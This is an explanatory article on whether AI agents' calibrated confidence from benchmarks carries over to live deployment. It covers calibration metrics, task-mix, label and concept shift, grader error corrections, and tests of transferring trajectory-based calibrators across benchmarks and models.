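# Does an AI agent's calibration on benchmarks hold in live deployment?

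## What it means for an agent to be calibrated

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a code shell or a company database. An agent can also report its confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that it succeeds at the task. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8.

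An airline might test an agent that rebooks flights and issues refunds on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. Its support team finds that tasks where the agent reports 0.8 confidence succeed 80% of the time, and that tasks with higher confidence succeed more often. The team therefore lets the agent complete changes alone when its confidence is at least 0.8, and has an employee check the rest first. The airline has accepted that one in five changes at the threshold will be wrong, and fewer at higher confidence. If tasks at 0.8 succeed only 60% of the time with real customers, errors at the threshold double, and the team gets no warning because the confidence scores look the same as they did in the test.

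An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. The full record of one run, including the actions, tool results and outcome, is called a trajectory. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) represents a trajectory as a chain of states, actions and observations in which each action depends on the whole history before it. If an agent rebooking a flight misreads the booking early on, that error stays in the input to every later step. Changing either the model or the scaffold may change how often the agent succeeds when its confidence is 0.8.

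### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask for it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked after each run ended, with the run's whole history still in the agent's input. They told the agent to consider whether it had met errors, how clear the task was and how reliable its tools had been, then reply with a number from 0 to 100. If the reply could not be parsed, a fallback rule computed a score from the number of errors in the run.

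In other designs, the agent states its confidence while there is still time to stop. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, rates its confidence by colour at the start of a session, after making a plan and whenever it answers a question about the code. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state its confidence at each step, using a reward that depends on the eventual outcome of the task and is highest, on average, for an honest probability.

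A language model also produces a kind of confidence by default. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output. This reflects how likely the wording was rather than how likely the agent is to be right. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer but can have different probabilities. The measure also doesn't account for errors caused by a faulty tool, and providers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities.

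The remaining common source is a calibrator, a function fitted on past trajectories with known outcomes that turns raw signals into a probability. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* presents one that uses features of the entire run, whereas earlier methods used only the final action. Calibrators require labelled runs, and Rabanser and colleagues object that such predictors are specific to the model they were fitted on.

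A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) therefore argue that every evaluation should name the confidence signal it tests.

Calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task, either. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this with a coin example in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a single coin flip lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. The airline's rule therefore needs a probability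 for the whole task.

### Twenty tasks, worked through

Write c for the confidence in a task and y for its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Perfect calibration means that, for every value p that the agent uses, the probability of y = 1 among tasks with c = p is p. With real data one groups tasks into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate. Suppose the airline's agent attempts twenty test tasks and uses only three confidence values:

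| Confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| All (mean 0.65) | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | +0.05 |

The calibration gap is the mean confidence minus the success rate:

gap = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.65 − 0.60 = +0.05

A positive gap means overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence. At +0.05 this agent looks nearly faultless, but only because its timidity at 0.2 offsets much of its overconfidence at 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the two from cancelling. It takes the absolute gap in each bin and weights it by the share of tasks there:

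ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |mean confidence in bin b − success rate in bin b|
= (5/20)(0.2) + (5/20)(0) + (10/20)(0.2) = 0.15

Overconfidence and underconfidence also cancel out over the course of a run. When Lin and colleagues had an open-weight model answer 300 questions by searching for documents, its forecasts of success were on average 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth, though only 15 runs reached the sixth step.

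ECE depends on how the tasks are binned, and falls to 0.05 if all twenty are put in a single bin. It is also unreliable on small samples, because success rates can differ from confidence by chance. Seven successes in ten tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93, so the table does not establish that the agent is overconfident at 0.9.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

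Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for the twenty tasks is 0.255, where lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of success. But the score reflects more than calibration. It equals a term for miscalibration (here 0.03), minus a term that rewards separating likely successes from likely failures (0.015), plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate (0.24).

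The AUROC measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The table has 12 successes and 8 failures, which make 96 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 44 pairs, and 33 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, the usual convention, gives an AUROC of 0.63. Ties are common when agents favour round numbers, and the formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts them as zero, which would lower the AUROC to 0.46.

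### Calibrated and useless

If the agent instead reported a confidence of 0.6, its average success rate, on every task, its gap and ECE would both be 0, and its Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.255 for its original confidence. The constant scores better on all three measures, but it is useless to the airline because it cannot distinguish safer requests from riskier ones. Only the AUROC, at 0.5, reflects this.

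A real agent's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures. Lin and colleagues ran a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. The agent's stated confidence was far too high and ranked runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293. After a standard recalibration, which adjusts the numbers without reversing their order, the calibration error fell below 0.001. The AUROC was then 0.498, about chance, and the Brier score was 0.098, the same as for a constant forecast at the average success rate. By calibration error alone, this was the best of the four forecasts the study compared on those runs.

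Conversely, a signal can rank well without its values corresponding to fixed success rates. Cognition, Devin's vendor, reports that sessions rated green were twice as likely as those rated red to end in a merged pull request (a code change accepted into the project). This ratio describes only ranking. It would be the same if green sessions succeeded 90% of the time and red ones 45%, or if the rates were 40% and 20%. A team deciding what to leave unsupervised would want to know the actual rates.

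Recalibrating the twenty tasks shows why the airline needs both properties. Calibrated confidence for the three bins would be 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The ECE drops to 0, the AUROC stays at 0.63, and no task is above 0.8. Every request then goes to an employee, which is correct on this evidence because the agent was not that reliable in any bin. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats calibration and discrimination (the ranking ability) as separate components of predictability, and Lin and colleagues recommend reporting a calibration measure, a proper score and a ranking measure side by side. Across the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, calibration improved noticeably in recent releases, but on one of their two benchmarks discrimination did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

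### Sandbox, live benchmark, deployment

τ-bench is a sandboxed benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks in a frozen, self-contained environment with automatic grading. The agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, changes records in a database, and succeeds if the final database matches the target. GAIA's questions require browsing and file handling, and Rabanser and colleagues ran its 165 validation tasks with access to the open web. Used that way, GAIA is a live benchmark, meaning the questions and answer key stay fixed while the websites change. In deployment, both the tasks and the environment change.

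| | Sandboxed benchmark | Live benchmark | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixed set | Fixed set | Whatever users bring, in shifting proportions |
| Environment | Frozen copy | Real sites and services | Real systems, where actions have lasting effects |
| Users | None, or simulated | Usually none | Real people, who may be vague, change their minds or give up |
| Grading | Automatic check against a target | Check against an answer that may go out of date | Traces such as a merged code change, a reopened ticket or a rating |
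| Agent | One version | One version per test | Model, prompts and tools that change over time |

In deployment, it can be unclear whether an agent's run succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce an acceptable-looking result that breaks an unstated rule, and nobody has settled whether such runs count as failures. A benchmark applies its own grading rule, which can be wrong. The agent itself can also change, since model providers release updates often and even a small edit to a prompt can alter its behaviour.

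An agent's confidence also affects its work in live deployment, whereas in a benchmark it is usually recorded beside the result and has no influence on it. Devin asks clarifying questions when its rating is below green, and a good answer from the developer can make a task succeed despite a low initial rating. The airline's rule likewise sends some requests to an employee, and the airline may never learn how the agent would have handled them.

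### One agent, one task set

When an agent is calibrated on a test, it succeeded on about 80% of the tasks that received a confidence of 0.8. That rate is an average, so some of those tasks may have been near-certain and others close to a coin toss. The success rate at the same confidence can be different for other tasks or another agent.

There is plenty of evidence that calibration varies between models and between benchmarks. On the same 300 search questions, with the same prompts and step budget, Lin and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.125 for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B and 0.248 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini answered more questions correctly (72% against 66%). Rabanser and colleagues tested the same models on two benchmarks and found severe overconfidence in all their agents on τ-bench but noticeably better calibration on GAIA, so one figure can't be treated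 as a fixed trait of a model. The tasks, the scaffold and the wording of the confidence prompt all differed between the two benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents are better calibrated in sandboxes or on live websites.

The same pattern appears in plain question answering without tools. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions of four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers no model could know. Its overall gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the test's mix of question types.

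A team that wants a calibration figure for its own agent will often find no published one to start from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review is described as illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. GPT-4's technical report had included calibration, and later releases dropped the practice. Standard agent benchmarks also do not report whether an agent can recognise that it is likely to fail, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Lin and colleagues, whose survey has a core of 120 papers, found no shared collection of agent trajectories from several domains for comparing confidence methods. The obstacle is mostly habit, because measuring calibration takes one confidence and one verdict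 per task, and a benchmark with automatic grading already supplies the verdict.

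## How calibration is lost when tasks, success rates or grading change

Suppose the airline's agent succeeded on 80% of the test tasks where its confidence was 0.8, but is recorded as succeeding on only 66% of live tasks at the same confidence. The agent itself may not have changed. Customers may be making harder requests, success may have become rarer overall, the booking system may have changed, or the grading check may be rejecting good work. Any of these can cause the same drop, and each needs a different fix.

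The theory of these changes comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as an image or a set of symptoms, to one of a few classes. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, follows a taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. In label shift, the overall frequency of each outcome changes, but the mix of inputs within each outcome stays the same. In concept shift, the probability of the outcome given the input changes. For an agent, the input is the task and the trajectory, and the outcome is success or failure. Grading error falls outside the taxonomy because it changes the recorded outcome, not the outcome itself.

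### When the task mix changes

Take an agent that gives every task a confidence of 0.8. It succeeds at 90% of easy tasks, such as changing a seat, and at 50% of hard ones, such as rebooking a family across two airlines. On a benchmark with 75% easy tasks, its success rate is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

and its calibration gap is zero. In deployment only 40% of the requests are easy, so the rate becomes

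0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.66

and the gap is 0.14. The agent handles each kind of task as well as it ever did. Every ten percentage points of traffic that move from easy to hard cost it 0.04, and 75% easy is the only mix at which it is calibrated.

To see this in general, look at the tasks with confidence p. Write w_g for the share of them that belong to task type g, and r_g for the success rate of that type. Then

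P(y = 1 | c = p) = Σ w_g r_g

Calibration on average means that this sum equals p for the benchmark's shares. The separate rates can lie far from p, as 0.9 and 0.5 do, provided that they average out to it, and new shares give a new average. Calibration within each type means that r_g = p for every g. In that case any new shares w′_g give

Σ w′_g r_g = p Σ w′_g = p

because shares always add up to 1. So calibration within types survives every change of mix. The proof needs one condition, which is that a task of a given type and confidence succeeds as often in deployment as it did on the benchmark.

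An agent calibrated on each type of task would report 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.5 for hard ones. Its mean confidence in deployment would match the true success rate of 0.66 without refitting. The airline's rule would also work better, since easy requests would go through and hard ones would reach an employee.

The idea of requiring calibration within many groups at once comes from fairness research. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. If the lender gave every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate, its predictions would be perfectly calibrated for that community but would still shut out members who were good risks. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, on every group in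 a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, but each must be reasonably large, and a simple computation on an individual's data must be able to determine whether they belong to it. An airline could use groups such as bookings with several passengers, or runs in which a tool returned an error.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, credit Kim and colleagues (2022) with showing that such predictors can adapt to new populations without retraining, and work out when this holds under covariate shift. The answer depends on how well the groups capture the ratio of each task's new frequency to its old one. In the example, the ratio is about 0.53 for every easy task and 2.4 for every hard one, so two groups are enough. If family rebookings also became more common among the hard tasks, the ratio would vary within that group, and calibration on hard tasks as a whole would no longer guarantee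 calibration on the new mix. Finer groups would help, but each needs its own graded runs. Ye and Li also find that running the procedure too long increases prediction error.

Reweighting benchmark results cannot account for task types that the benchmark lacks, because their frequency there is zero. Such task types are likely to be common for an agent that takes free-text requests from the public.

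### When the overall success rate changes

Under label shift, successes become rarer or more common, but the distribution of confidence scores stays the same among successful tasks and among failed tasks. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) uses the example of a disease outbreak, when a patient with given symptoms is more likely to have the disease than before, although the disease still causes the same symptoms.

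Write π for the success rate in the test and π′ for the new one. If the agent was calibrated in the test, Bayes' rule gives the odds of success at confidence c as

c / (1 − c) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(c | y = 1) / P(c | y = 0)]

Label shift replaces π with π′ and leaves the last factor as it was. Dividing the new equation by the old one gives

new odds = old odds × r, where r = [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

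and the corrected confidence is c′ = rc / (rc + 1 − c). If the success rate falls from 50% to 30%, the overall odds fall from 1 to 3/7, so r is about 0.43. A confidence of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. These become 1.71 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.63. The airline would have to raise its threshold from 0.80 to about 0.90 to keep the same error rate there.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-outcome version of the formula for adjusting predicted probabilities to a new base rate, assuming that only the base rate changes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived it for any number of classes and described it as already well known. Their example was medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on data from such a study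 assigns probabilities as if half of all patients were sick.

The effect on the two kinds of measure shows up in a small example. Suppose an agent uses only the values 0.8 and 0.2, and 100 tasks from the test are followed by 100 tasks after the success rate has dropped:

| Confidence | Tasks in test | Successes | Tasks later | Successes | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 38 | 24 | 0.63 |
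| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 62 | 6 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |

In both periods 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures have confidence 0.8, as label shift requires. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.13. The AUROC stays at 0.80 because it compares a random success with a random failure, so the number of each doesn't matter. The odds correction brings the ECE back to 0 and doesn't change the AUROC, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

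The correction requires the new success rate, which a team may not have. Saerens and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it without any new outcomes. The method starts from the old rate, corrects every confidence, takes the average of the corrected values as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. For the later tasks in the table, the estimates start 0.50, 0.43, 0.38, 0.35 and settle at 0.30, which is correct. Estimates from real classifiers are less accurate. On artificial data with a network trained at a rate of 50%, the method gave 33.0% on average when the true rate was 30%, and 14.7% when it was 10%.

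The method also needs good confidence scores. Alexandari and colleagues note that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and they got the best results by recalibrating first, with an adjustment for each class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must be reasonably accurate, a condition that later papers rarely mention. For example, the scores of the agent that reports 0.8 for everything are the same before and after the task mix changes, so the method's estimate of the success rate stays at 0.80 when the true rate is 0.66.

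Even the true success rate is not enough to correct an agent's confidence if the rate changed for a reason other than label shift. The earlier example agent is calibrated within each task type, reporting 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.5 for hard ones. When the mix of tasks changes, its success rate drops from 80% to 66%, but its confidence is still right for both types. If a team saw only the drop and applied the odds correction, it would lower 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.5 to 0.33, making the agent underconfident by 0.14 on average.

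There is a reason to expect this kind of failure with agents. Alexandari and colleagues tie label shift to cases in which the outcome causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms, but an agent's actions mostly cause its success or failure. The label shift assumption can still hold approximately, because something in the task may shape both the actions and the outcome. An impossible request, for example, tends to produce both a confused run and a failure. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied the odds correction to forecasts of failure for coding agents, and the average gap fell from 0.106 to 0.042. However, Cao took the new success rates from the outcomes themselves, which a team wouldn't have in advance. The correction also failed for one agent that had succeeded on every task, since its odds of success were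 infinite.

### When the same task becomes harder or easier

Now suppose that customers make the same requests in the same proportions, but the airline has added a confirmation page to its refund form. An agent that misses the page leaves the refund unfinished. The success rate at confidence 0.8 is no longer 0.8, and the old data don't determine the new rate. A different change, such as a clearer form, might instead raise the agent's success rate and leave it underconfident.

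The agent's confidence can't be corrected here without checking how some of the new tasks turned out. Suppose the agent submits 100 refunds at confidence 0.8, and each time the tool returns "request received". If the refund system works as before, 80 customers get their money. If a new back-office rule silently blocks some refunds, only 50 do. The trajectories and confidence scores are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these must give the same corrected confidence. A value of 0.80 would be wrong by 0.30 in the second case, and the best compromise, 0.65, would be wrong by 0.15 in both.

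The corrections for task mix and label shift are exempt from this argument only because they assume that part of the old relationship still holds. Alexandari and colleagues say that the problem is intractable without some assumption about the nature of the shift. Many changes to an environment leave traces, such as failed clicks or longer runs, and an agent that takes account of them may lower its confidence. But the traces show only that something is different, and outcome data are still needed to determine how much a failed click now reduces the chance of success.

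Recalibrated image classifiers can become poorly calibrated again when images are harder to recognise. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on images that had been blurred or otherwise distorted in 16 ways, at five intensities each, without changing the correct answers. Some of the networks had been recalibrated with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single fitted number. Their ECE stayed low when the distortion was slight but rose significantly as it grew. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave better calibration under heavy distortion, though it did not remove the problem.

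Calibration within groups offers only limited protection here. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that the usual guarantee covers covariate shift but does not directly extend to changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The paper extends the method to groups defined by inputs and outcomes together, and proves that calibration on such groups amounts to invariance, meaning that the same signal predicts the same success rate in every environment considered. A calibrator built this way would drop signals whose relation to success differed between websites, but it would still have no information about a redesign that none of those websites had gone through.

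### When the grader makes mistakes

An agent can also look miscalibrated when it is doing just as well as before. Let p be the true success rate among tasks at some confidence. Let a be the share of correct results that the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong results that it accepts. The grader passes a fraction 1 − a of the correct results and a fraction b of the wrong ones, so the measured success rate is

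m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and the grader marks 10% of its successes as failures and none of its failures as successes, the measured success rate is 72%. A perfectly calibrated agent would therefore appear overconfident by 8 percentage points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for graders that are themselves language models. In their example the grader accepts 30% of wrong results and rejects 10% of correct ones. The measured rate is then 0.3 + 0.6p, which is too high when p is below 0.75 and too low above it. An agent with perfect calibration would look like this:

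| Confidence and true success rate | Measured success rate | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | +0.06 |

So the agent seems underconfident on hard tasks and slightly overconfident on easy ones, but both findings are false. The same grading error rates also worsen the measured ranking, lowering the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.69 on the 100 test tasks in the label-shift example. A lenient grader can also hide overconfidence. If it accepts half of all wrong results, a true success rate of 0.6 appears as 0.8, and an agent that is overconfident by 0.2 looks perfectly calibrated.

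Benchmarks and deployments rarely use the same grader, and that difference alone can create a calibration gap. A calibrator fitted with the strict grader above would learn to report 0.72 for tasks the agent actually gets right 80% of the time. In live use, the airline might count a request as a success unless the customer complains. If customers let 30% of wrong results pass and never complain about a correct one, the measured success rate for the same tasks is 0.86. The agent then looks underconfident by 0.14 only because the definition of success has changed.

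Solving the formula for p gives the correction

p = (m − b) / (1 − a − b)

which turns 0.72 back into 0.80. Lee and colleagues trace it to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who used it to correct estimates of how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. To find a and b, people have to grade a sample of results themselves. With the error rates in the table and a measured rate of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 such results are needed to narrow the confidence interval for the true rate to less than 0.1. That is for a single overall rate. Calibration requires a rate for each confidence level, and the same 200 will serve for all of them only if the grader errs equally often at every level.

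Comparisons between models make that doubtful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a grader's quality as 1 − a − b, where a and b are its error rates. This is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one grader scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models can make the more accurate model appear worse, with a confidence interval that makes the wrong ranking look conclusive. Because the correction divides by 1 − a − b, a poor grader also magnifies any mistake in a or b. The same problem could arise between confidence levels if graders miss wrong results more often when the summary is fluent and confident than when it is apologetic.

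The correction fails completely when the grader misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) finds that a language model that grades agents handling customer transactions catches about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people identify. In one batch the grader reported no defects, so the formula estimated that there were none, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

### What changes when the classifier is an agent

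Most of these results assume that the examples are independent, but an agent's runs often aren't, because they share tools. If a payment service goes down for an afternoon, every run that needs it fails, and 100 failures may all come from one outage. A calibration estimate from that afternoon is much less certain than one from the same number of independent runs, and an estimate from a week without outages may be a poor guide to calibration during the next one.

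Unlike a classifier, an agent partly creates its own inputs. When a website adds a login page, the agent's runs become longer, which changes the inputs (covariate shift). Long runs may also succeed less often than they used to, which changes the relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift). When both shifts occur together, a correction designed for only one of them will be partly wrong.

These causes can also combine. If the airline's task mix changes as in the first example and the grader rejects a tenth of correct results, the measured success rate on tasks at confidence 0.8 will be 0.66 × 0.9, or about 0.59. The harder mix accounts for 0.14 of the apparent gap of 0.21, and the grader for 0.07. A single change to the booking system could produce the same 0.59. To tell which had happened, the airline would have to break the results down by task type and have someone regrade a sample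 by hand.

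## Carrying a calibrator to new tasks and to a new agent

The airline could fit a calibrator on its test runs and keep using it when customers bring new kinds of request, or after it replaces the agent's model. Researchers have tested both cases by fitting a calibrator on one set of benchmark runs and applying it, unchanged, to runs on other tasks or by other models. These experiments measure how much calibration is lost, but they are indirect evidence about live use because all the runs were on benchmarks with known correct results.

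### Turning a run into 48 numbers

*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, published by Salesforce AI Research in January 2026, contains the broadest test on new tasks. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduces a run of any length to 48 numbers, computed from the token probabilities that the model produces while writing each step.

Nineteen of the 48 features describe how the probabilities change from one step to the next. Fourteen describe the first and last steps, ten describe how steady the probabilities are, and five describe the length of the run and of its steps. Suppose a run has three steps with average token probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The changes between steps are −0.3 and +0.2, so three of the features are the average change (−0.05), the largest fall (−0.3) and the change from start to finish (−0.1).

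A logistic model turns the features into a confidence:

c = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b

Here the x values are the features, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the model to runs with known outcomes. The fitting also penalises large weights (regularisation), because 48 unpenalised weights could fit noise in a small sample, and the largest benchmarks here supplied only 500 runs each. One version of the method shrinks all the weights, while a second, "reduced" version sets many of them to exactly zero, keeping about 23 features on one benchmark and about 5 on another. The figures below come from the reduced version, which was usually better.

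The main transfer tests used GPT-4.1 as the agent, running in smolagents, a lightweight scaffold where each action is a piece of Python code that can call tools such as web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts on 90–95% of a checked sample.

When the researchers fitted a calibrator on some runs from a benchmark and tested it on other runs from the same benchmark, it was better calibrated than the agent's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of questions that are hard even for experts, the calibrator's ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the calibrator's ECE was 0.068, compared with 0.121 for stated confidence.

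### From one benchmark to another

The researchers then applied each calibrator to benchmarks it had not been fitted on. The table compares the results with those of a calibrator fitted on the target benchmark. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several documents, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions with implied steps, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems.

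| Fitted on → tested on | Rough success rates | ECE, transferred | ECE, fitted on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 80% → 70% | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 80% → 40% | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 85% → 85% | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 85% → 90% | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
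| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 85% → 10% | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The calibrator fitted on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than the one fitted on HotpotQA itself, but the difference of 0.012 is about one standard deviation of the HotpotQA calibrator's score across repeated runs, so the two are best treated as equal. The calibrator fitted on MMLU-Pro was very poorly calibrated on HLE, with an ECE of 0.504, yet it ranked HLE runs as well as a calibrator fitted on HLE.

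The success rates in the table are estimates from the Brier scores. For a well-calibrated forecast, the Brier score is a little below π(1 − π), where π is the success rate. The HLE calibrator's score of 0.090 gives a π of about 0.1, and the MMLU-Pro calibrator's score of 0.117 gives about 0.85. Rates of 0.9 and 0.15 would fit the same scores, but the agent's stated confidence was off by 0.66 on HLE and 0.45 on GPQA, and an overconfident agent can only be that far off on benchmarks where it often fails.

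### Does the success rate explain it?

The paper attributes the failures to differences in how the agent reasons, since MMLU-Pro asks for a choice among options while HLE needs open-ended work. It also suggests that transfer from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA worked because both have short answers in a fixed format. The estimated success rates offer a simpler explanation, since they were similar on MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA and far lower on HLE.

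The full set of transfers mostly supports this. Eight benchmarks give 56 ways to fit a calibrator on one and test it on another. ECE was below 0.10 in 12 of these transfers and above 0.25 in 24. All 12 good transfers were among the five benchmarks where the agent seems to have succeeded on at least 70% of tasks. The error also appears in the opposite direction. A calibrator fitted on HLE, where success was rare, had an ECE of 0.690 on MMLU-Pro, which is close to the difference between the two success rates.

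However, this is not pure label shift, which would leave a calibrator's AUROC the same on its source and its target. The MMLU-Pro calibrator's AUROC fell from 0.749 on MMLU-Pro to 0.645 on HLE. The two nearly identical values in the last row of the table compare different calibrators on HLE. They show that no calibrator fitted on HLE ranked its runs much better than the transferred one, so most of the transferred calibrator's extra error came from the level of its confidence.

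The error is also smaller than label shift predicts. A calibrator matched to an 85% success rate, with the separation measured on MMLU-Pro, would give even failed runs an average confidence of about 0.75. About nine-tenths of the HLE runs failed, so the average confidence there would be about 0.76, which exceeds the success rate by about 0.66. The measured ECE of 0.504 implies an average confidence of about 0.60, so the features did lower confidence on the harder questions, but not by nearly enough.

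One transfer doesn't fit the explanation. The calibrator fitted on HotpotQA, where the agent succeeded about 70% of the time, had an ECE of only 0.129 on HLE. The SimpleQA calibrator, fitted at a similar success rate, had an ECE of 0.389 there. With few runs and only a handful of selected features, two calibrators can look equally good on easy tasks and behave very differently on hard ones, so a team can't tell how its calibrator will behave on hard tasks by testing it on the original ones.

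The agent's model also affects which transfers work. The researchers repeated the transfers with GPT-4o, fitting and testing on its own runs. From SimpleQA to GPQA, the ECE was 0.110 with GPT-4o and 0.304 with GPT-4.1. From SimpleQA to MATH500, it was 0.476 with GPT-4o and 0.081 with GPT-4.1. The reason may be that GPT-4o succeeded less often on SimpleQA, which would make its calibrator fit hard benchmarks better and easy ones worse. The paper describes transfer as stable across the two models, which is true of the averages but not of the individual pairs.

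If the airline fits its calibrator on requests the agent usually handles well, the calibrator could give high confidence to failures when customers bring harder requests. The scores might still rank riskier requests lower, but those above a threshold of 0.8 would succeed less often than they did in the test.

### Fitting on many benchmarks at once

A calibrator fitted on one benchmark reflects that benchmark's difficulty, so a natural remedy is to fit it on several. The Salesforce researchers fitted their General Agent Calibrator on pooled runs from seven benchmarks and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, whose tasks require the most planning and tool use.

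| Tested on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Calibrator from the knowledge benchmarks | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Calibrator from the reasoning benchmarks | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| General Agent Calibrator (reduced) | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Calibrator fitted on GAIA (reduced) | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The general calibrator had less than half the ECE of the single-domain calibrators, and a lower ECE than the one fitted on GAIA itself, but it was worse on the other two measures. If the agent solved about 40% of the GAIA tasks, as the Brier scores suggest, giving every task a confidence of 0.4 would produce a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the general calibrator's 0.245. The general calibrator ranks runs better than chance, but its remaining miscalibration cancels the benefit.

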